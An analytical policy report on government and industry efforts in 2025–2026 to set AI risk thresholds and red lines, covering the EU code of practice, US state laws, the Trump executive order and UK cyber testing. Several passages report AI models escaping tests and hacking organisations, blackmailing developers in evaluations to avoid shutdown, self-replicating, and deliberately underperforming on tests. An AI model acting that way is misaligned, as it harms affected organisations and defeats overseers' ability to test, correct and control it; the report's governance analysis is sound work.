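The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no systemic-risk model, and the safety chapter does not apply to firms without one. IBM and Mistral AI had also signed the companies' pledge in Seoul, but neither had published a safety framework by December 2025.

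Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supports AI safety but objected to other parts of the code, especially those on copyright. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency rules.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

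A provider of a systemic-risk model that has not signed the code must still comply with the law by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses, according to the commentary on *Article 55*. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration objected that this amounted to forcing American companies to sign. The complaint has some basis, since the prospect of smaller fines puts pressure on companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline.

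### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not punish anyone for neglecting them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the new enforcement system, which includes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The chairs of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 staff in the office's safety unit alone.

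The first difficult case came before the Commission's powers took effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July.

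On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He had found the office very cooperative until then, but it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

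The Commission's language became sharper in September. Asked about the incidents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases, the first time the Commission had done so in connection with specific incidents.

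In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches, including whether they affected any EU organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

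It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. However, Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts doubted in October that the Act extends that far.

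This defence is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic because they signed the code, agreeing to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is a way of showing compliance with the Act. If the Act does not cover a particular test, the Commission may have no legal means of enforcing the promise.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, and left the compute figure to a government decree. The law took effect on 22 January 2026.

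The table sets out the main numbers in each law, with New York's in their amended form.

| Law | Number | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Compute | The developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for a developer of such a model | Revenue | The developer must also publish and follow a safety framework |
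| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Harm | Defines the "catastrophic risk" that the framework must address |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Compute | Brings the model within the law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Annual revenue above $500 million, for a developer of such a model | Revenue | The developer must publish and follow a safety framework |
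| New York, RAISE Act | The same casualties or damage as in California | Harm | Defines the risk that the framework must address |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, along with other criteria | Compute | The developer must assess and reduce risks, monitor for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Total annual sales of 1 trillion won, 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea | Revenue or reach | A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a local representative |

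The compute thresholds in the other three laws are ten times higher than the EU's. The EU would presume that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the other three laws would not cover it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed all four thresholds. If its developer had only $100 million in revenue, however, California would require a report on the model but not a framework.

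The harm figures come closest to the thresholds the Seoul ministers wanted. California's legislators set a fairly low figure for catastrophe, so large developers there have to deal with risks much smaller than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The legislators also specified that the model would have to be involved in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. These include both of the dangers named in Seoul.

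But the figure of 50 casualties describes only the size of a disaster. To work as a threshold for models, it would need to be paired with a probability, or with a level of capability at which such a disaster becomes too likely. SB 53 refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk". It requires each large developer to explain how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer must consider its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law does not specify a result at which deployment is forbidden.

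California did make companies' promises enforceable. A large developer that does not follow its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it can still revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce a weak threshold but cannot strengthen it. The law may even give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

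New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have banned the deployment of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This would have been a legislated stopping rule, though courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The amendments removed the ban, but New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million.

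South Korea co-hosted the summit where ministers made their plan, but its own AI law contains no threshold for severe risk. The science ministry can order a company to correct a breach of its safety duties. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

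### Whether these are government thresholds

The EU has arguably produced something like what the Seoul ministers planned. Public authorities have endorsed a list of severe risks, and developers must set measurable thresholds for each. A model that passes a tier needs stronger safeguards but is not automatically banned, much as the ministers intended. A regulator can see the thresholds, test the model and penalise a company whose precautions are inadequate. The companies' role is consistent with the ministers' plan, which included working with them. California also defines catastrophe in law and allows fines for companies that ignore their own frameworks.

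The case against counting the EU code as fulfilment of the Seoul pledge is that companies still decide how much risk is acceptable. The ministers had planned to identify thresholds themselves, whereas the EU has identified the risks and told companies to set the thresholds. This is still better than having no limits, because companies must justify their thresholds to the regulator and keep to them, and the regulator may object to any that are too lax.

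This second argument is stronger. The numbers that governments themselves set determine which companies and models the laws cover, or how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. A tester could not use any of them to judge whether a given model has become too dangerous.

The EU's list of four risks has a better claim to count towards the Seoul pledge if the test is whether governments adopted a shared list of dangerous capabilities. The member states, including the five that signed in Seoul, backed it through the AI Board's endorsement. But it came about six months after the Paris deadline, and the other 22 countries that signed in Seoul did not take part in adopting it. California's list is similar, but a state legislature wrote it and could not act for the United States.

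The AI Office could still create a government threshold through enforcement. If it told a company that its tier for biological weapons was too high, it would have to give reasons, and other developers would probably treat those reasons as a guide to the limit. The office has not announced any such decision. The investigations it is reportedly preparing concern models that escaped from tests, not where OpenAI or Anthropic set their thresholds.

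## Calls for international red lines, 2025 to 2026

The EU and California leave companies to choose their own thresholds. Over the same period, scientists and campaigners asked governments for stricter limits, known as international red lines, which would ban certain AI behaviours and uses whatever the safeguards. The main campaign urged governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. In the autumn of 2026 the UN's human rights chief, its Secretary-General and several presidents and prime ministers called for common limits of some sort. But by early December governments had not agreed on any red line or threshold for frontier models.

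### One capability, two rules

A threshold of the kind ministers planned in Seoul marks the point at which a model needs safeguards, while a red line marks what nobody may build or do. Both can apply to the same capability, such as autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without human permission. In a test on a simulated network, for example, a model might copy its own weights to a rented server and start running there in eight attempts out of ten.

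Under the ministers' approach, this result would mean that the model poses a severe risk without safeguards. The developer could cut the model off from the open internet, store its weights where it cannot reach them, and monitor what it does. If these measures worked well enough, the developer could keep working on the model and sell access to it.

Under a red line against models that can replicate themselves, the company would have to stop using such a model, even with stronger safeguards. It could either retrain the model until the ability was gone or abandon it.

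The difference between a red line and a threshold depends on what "can" means. Someone might argue that a well-confined model cannot copy itself, whatever its skills. On that reading, safeguards count and the red line becomes a threshold again. Whoever drafts the rule therefore has to say whether it forbids the skill or only the act.

### The Beijing statement

Scientists proposed a ban of this kind two months before the Seoul summit. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) held their second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 experts signed its statement. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, UK government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

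The five red lines concerned replication and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* reports that the first would allow an AI system to copy or improve itself only with explicit human approval and help. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, and suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

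On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI. But this was not a binding commitment, and in May China did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

The dangers that ministers named in Seoul overlap with three of the Beijing red lines: help with weapons, replication without permission, and deception. The scientists had wanted to ban these, but the ministers treated them as reasons for safeguards. In September 2024 IDAIS moved closer to the ministers' approach by adding early-warning thresholds below the red lines.

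### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The campaign for red lines grew much larger on 22 September 2025, when two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. The Future Society had already asked for clear thresholds before the Paris summit. The campaigners define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

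More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers, among them Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Several signatories had worked on thresholds or AI law in other roles. Robert Trager moderated the experts' session in Palaiseau, Scott Wiener wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament.

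People from the companies signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. They signed as individuals and did not commit their employers. One frontier developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), signed as an organisation. It had also joined the companies' pledge in Seoul.

The campaigners cite Seoul mostly for the companies' pledge, quoting its promise to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. They do not mention the ministers' plan, which is strange, because a plan by 27 governments and the EU would have been the better precedent for a campaign addressed to governments. They even suggest that states turn the companies' voluntary pledges into "shared risk thresholds", although the British government had said that countries agreed in Seoul to develop almost exactly that.

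The campaign also describes two different goals for the end of 2026. The call urges governments to reach an agreement by then, with red lines already operational and robustly enforced. In their answers to common questions, the campaigners describe a more modest goal, which is either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement from a group of willing states launching them. The second goal is more realistic, since a treaty with an inspection system usually takes years, but a government could meet it without prohibiting anything.

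### What the examples would prohibit

The campaigners do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They do offer about ten examples, divided into uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems. Six of them show how much the examples differ in strictness:

| Subject | What the rule would ban | What would make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Giving an AI system launch authority or critical command decisions | Nothing |
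| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI systems that facilitate their development | Nothing, although a company could still build such a system and keep it undeployed |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization | Removing the ability or, on a looser reading, making it depend on permission |
| Cyberattacks | The "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | A controlled release |
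| Impersonation | AI systems that make users believe they are dealing with a human | Telling users that it is an AI |
| Shutdown | Developing systems that people cannot terminate at once after losing control of them | A working means of shutting them down |

Only the first is plainly a red line by the campaigners' definition. A company can satisfy several of the others by adding a safeguard, so they work much like the thresholds the ministers had in mind. A government that agreed to ban the uncontrolled release of cyber agents, for example, would still have to decide which safeguards make a release controlled.

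The campaigners also describe company frameworks as red lines already in use, and quote OpenAI's rule for models with Critical cyber capabilities. This rule too is a threshold rather than a red line, because OpenAI was able to release GPT-6 Astra once it had added protections.

The mixture may help the campaign politically, because a government can support some version of the idea without accepting an outright ban. But it also makes it harder to judge how much governments agree. Two states might both support a red line on cyberattacks even though one wants to forbid a class of models and the other wants stricter access controls.

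### New Delhi and Geneva

The campaigners hoped to use two meetings in 2026. States could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. In Geneva in July, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, could summarise clear and verifiable red lines in an outcome document after consulting scientists, companies and civil society.

Neither meeting appears to have done so. The campaign's list of its achievements since its launch includes a workshop held in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement by governments there. The campaigners would have had every reason to advertise a prohibition or a threshold for severe risk if the New Delhi declaration had contained one.

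The July meeting in Geneva probably did not settle on common baselines for frontier AI. The best evidence is that Secretary-General António Guterres still asked for them on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that countries must use the Global Dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel to build cooperation, which meant "agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI systems" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

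### Türk's call for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave the campaign its most direct official support. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He said that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines", backed by independent verification (Euronews (2026)).

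Türk also gave two examples of AI that he considered "too powerful": one that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, points out that both had precedents. An OpenAI model had broken out of a test in July, and more than one laboratory had published evaluations in which models behaved like blackmailers. Türk did not connect either example to a named system.

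These examples come closer to a government threshold than most official language does, because an outsider could often establish whether a model had escaped. But a rule triggered by an escape may take effect only after damage has begun. Escape also depends on the test environment, so a mediocre model in a badly built test could count as too powerful, while a more capable model in a better test would not. Blackmail in an invented scenario is even harder to interpret, because the tester creates the incentive for it.

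A week later, Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he asked the countries that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do and make human rights checks mandatory. He wanted China and the United States in particular to align their approaches. He also wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". Companies in effect do this when they set their own thresholds.

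Türk could not make rules himself. Governments at the Council had brought their own competing proposals for governing AI, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

### The leaders' call of September 2026

Heads of government referred to thresholds again on 21 September 2026. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate their standards. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

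The last phrase gives a threshold a different purpose. In Seoul, a model that crossed a threshold was supposed to have safeguards, and under a red line it would be illegal. Under this proposal, governments would meet if such a model existed. This smaller consequence might be easier to agree on, because no country would have to accept in advance what the meeting would decide. The leaders did not name any capability or level, and they proposed only to "explore" the institution, which was an even looser commitment than the ministers' plan to develop proposals.

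Nine of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement were on the list: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, were not on it when Finland published the call, and neither were France, the United States and China. Other leaders could still sign.

Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, describe how some of the support formed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada, who replied within ten minutes that his country would join. Carney had his own plan for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints.

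Two days after the leaders published their call, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be a true red line on what people do with a model, but it would not establish how capable a model has to be before a company must withhold it.

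Campaigners gave these efforts a mixed reception. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but argued that the situation required practical solutions. Other groups wanted to stop frontier development altogether, judging by the title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would avoid the need to define each dangerous ability, but somebody would still have to decide which models count as frontier models.

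### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron's 2025 summit had largely left severe risks aside, but he returned to them on 9 November 2026, when he hosted the launch of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at the Élysée Palace. The call is a joint declaration by governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the day after the launch, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

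The signatories named the dangers that the Paris summit had omitted: misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm".

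The declaration contains no threshold and no prohibition. The signatories did not say which signals count as precursors or which evaluation results should stop a release. They acknowledged the companies' Seoul commitments and the leaders' September call as earlier work, but left out the ministers' plan.

Two of the promises could still lead to limits. Developers agreed to build fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", even during training and internal use. This resembles the campaigners' example about shutdown but is weaker, because a company could have a working switch and never be obliged to use it. The mechanisms also would not help with a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which would include any thresholds those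 authorities set.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities in the version on the Canadian prime minister's site. The Élysée and Dutch versions also include verification, so negotiators seem to have worked on the text until a late stage.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the declaration set no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call, considered it too weak. Two other safety organisations, Bengio's LawZero and the non-profit SaferAI, supported it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

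### Guterres's appeal

Guterres set a new deadline on 23 November 2026, when he urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking in Bridgetown, Barbados, at the close of a special summit on AI safety. He also called for credible ways of evaluating powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

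For frontier models, Guterres asked for a process. He did not propose a threshold or a ban on a kind of model, though common baselines could eventually include either. He did ask for red lines on military uses. In his speech to the Security Council the next day, he repeated his demand for a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

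The Bridgetown summit issued its own call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

Even if governments meet Guterres's deadline, they will do so almost a year after the date in the Global Call and nearly three years after ministers had hoped to have threshold proposals ready.

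### Vague terms

The campaign's examples contain many terms that governments could interpret differently, such as "facilitate", "significantly" and "meaningful human control". Self-improvement is particularly difficult. If engineers use a model to write code for training its successor and approve every change, they have given explicit authorization. If they approve thousands of changes a day without reading most of them, it is hard to say whether that authorization is explicit.

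The campaigners reply that specialists should write the definitions, and that some have begun. In a March 2026 report, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways AI could be misused for such weapons. This is a good answer for chemical weapons, where inspectors and diplomats have decades of experience, but no comparable organisation exists for models that evade human control.

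The campaigners also report that six workshops, held in five countries over six months, repeatedly identified the same six subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children. Four of these match the risks in the EU code of practice, so there seems to be wide agreement about what is dangerous. But the campaign convened the workshops itself, which makes the agreement less impressive, and a list of subjects does not define any limits.

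### Verification

AI red lines would be harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons, which inspectors can count and watch being destroyed. A frontier model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and its abilities show up only in tests. A model may also deliberately underperform on those tests, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this.

The campaigners propose an impartial technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to develop auditing methods and check models from any company or country. They point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The comparison supports an international inspectorate, but it does not supply the missing test for whether an AI model has crossed a red line.

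The Beijing scientists had a better answer, which was to make developers prove that their models are safe. A model with inconclusive test results would then be held back, instead of being let through because a regulator could not prove it dangerous. This makes a red line enforceable even with poor tests. It would probably also stop many harmless models, because nobody can yet give mathematical proofs about the behaviour of a large model, so companies and their home governments would be likely to resist it.

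### Refusal by major powers

The United States and China did not sign the September call or the Paris Call, and a red line without them would not cover most of the leading developers. European and Canadian leaders and their aides told Zeff and colleagues that they saw Washington as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving American growth. Støre said that, in President Trump's view, only "beating China" mattered. This is a foreign leader's account, but it is consistent with Trump bringing together technology executives the same month to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

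The campaigners answer that rivals have agreed on limits before. States negotiated the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, and the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the need for guardrails on AI. The 2024 understanding is a real precedent, although neither country had to give up a product or a commercial advantage. The biological weapons treaty is a more awkward example, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. The campaigners go too far when they count Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, since he mainly warned against excessive regulation in his 2025 Paris speech.

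They also reply that smaller countries can begin alone, as they did with the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and an AI treaty without the two leading powers would have the same gap. Its members would need a way to influence foreign companies. In Venice, IDAIS suggested that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. The EU already has this kind of power over models sold in Europe, so a coalition that included it could affect American and Chinese developers without their governments' consent. The coalition could do little about models that a company or an army uses only at home.

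## Government control of single models and company proposals for common limits, 2026

The United States joined neither the leaders' call of September 2026 nor the Paris Call, but in June its government restricted specific models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials did not publish the capability level that prompted the restrictions. In November, senior figures at both companies suggested more general rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all frontier developers would promise not to cross, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law.

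### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the process had begun in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision in consultation with other officials.

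The United States, which had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, was now planning to set its own capability threshold. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, which ministers had left out of the dangers they named in Seoul. It sets no threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, or for models that evade human oversight.

Crossing the threshold would also have a milder consequence than the ministers intended. The order describes a voluntary arrangement with three steps:

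1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences first.

A May draft had allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump also wrote that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licensing or approval system.

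The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. It warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if it allowed too little time to find the risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen called the definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

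### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The government acted before defining the threshold. On 12 June, ten days after the order and seven weeks before the deadline, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related Anthropic model. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because an online service cannot easily check each user's nationality. Both became available again on 1 July.

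PYMNTS, a business news site, attributed the action to potential security concerns, a reason that does not amount to a criterion. De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days, during which the government had neither published criteria nor defined timelines. Customers who had built services on the models lost access without warning and had no defined way to regain it.

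The lack of a criterion also made the government's motives hard to judge. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, stresses this history but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. With a published threshold, outsiders could at least have asked whether the models exceeded it and whether the government treated other companies' models the same way.

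### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it released them that day to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The company did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

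By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's process, and officials had published no rules for choosing them. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. He said this was because the administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts needed to assess them. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the policy as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

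The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both argued that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. Legally, they may have overstated it. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the government could not impose mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that Trump's order does not invoke any. In practice, however, officials did not need the order. They used export controls on one company and then made a request to its main competitor, which had just seen those controls used.

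A threshold has to be fixed in advance, so none of this amounts to one. The government evidently considered three models too dangerous for an ordinary release, then changed its mind about all of them within weeks. Other developers could not tell from these decisions which abilities would get their models restricted or how to get a restriction lifted.

### The secret framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the next day that there were no plans to publish the framework and that only selected companies would know the details.

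The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent. But their central complaint is not in dispute, since the White House confirmed that it would not release the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

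Governments have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn what American agencies consider possible. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that the US government has for decades published the encryption key length or chip performance above which export controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She suggests that officials do the same for AI by naming the cyber capabilities that trigger a review. Before finishing training, a developer should be able to predict whether the government will review the model.

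If the NSA has set its threshold, the United States has a capability threshold chosen by a government, which the Seoul plan never produced. But the public cannot check whether a model has crossed it, and other countries cannot adopt it. According to De Mooy, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's institute, to stop publishing its model assessments.

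On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration had forced one company to withdraw its best models less than four months before it asked the whole industry to supervise itself.

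### A British test of OpenAI's threshold

Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on two OpenAI models on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers practise attacks. This one imitated a company's network, and the institute had hardened it without planting a way in.

Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed and did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cyberattacks.

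The test is good evidence that the models meet two parts of OpenAI's definition of Critical: working without human help and exploiting unknown flaws. It is weaker evidence that they could do this to many well-protected systems, because it used a single network that nobody was actively defending, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, which was right for measuring capability but means the result does not show how much an ordinary user of GPT-6 Astra could do.

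This was a useful check on a company's judgement, though it came almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The institute also measured the models against a level that OpenAI had chosen. If OpenAI had defined Critical more leniently, the same result might not have reached it. British ministers are not known to have given the institute its own threshold.

The US government held back the GPT-5.6 series in June, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not do what the two Critical models did every time. American officials therefore seem to have acted at a capability level below OpenAI's Critical threshold, though it is impossible to say how far below without knowing their criterion.

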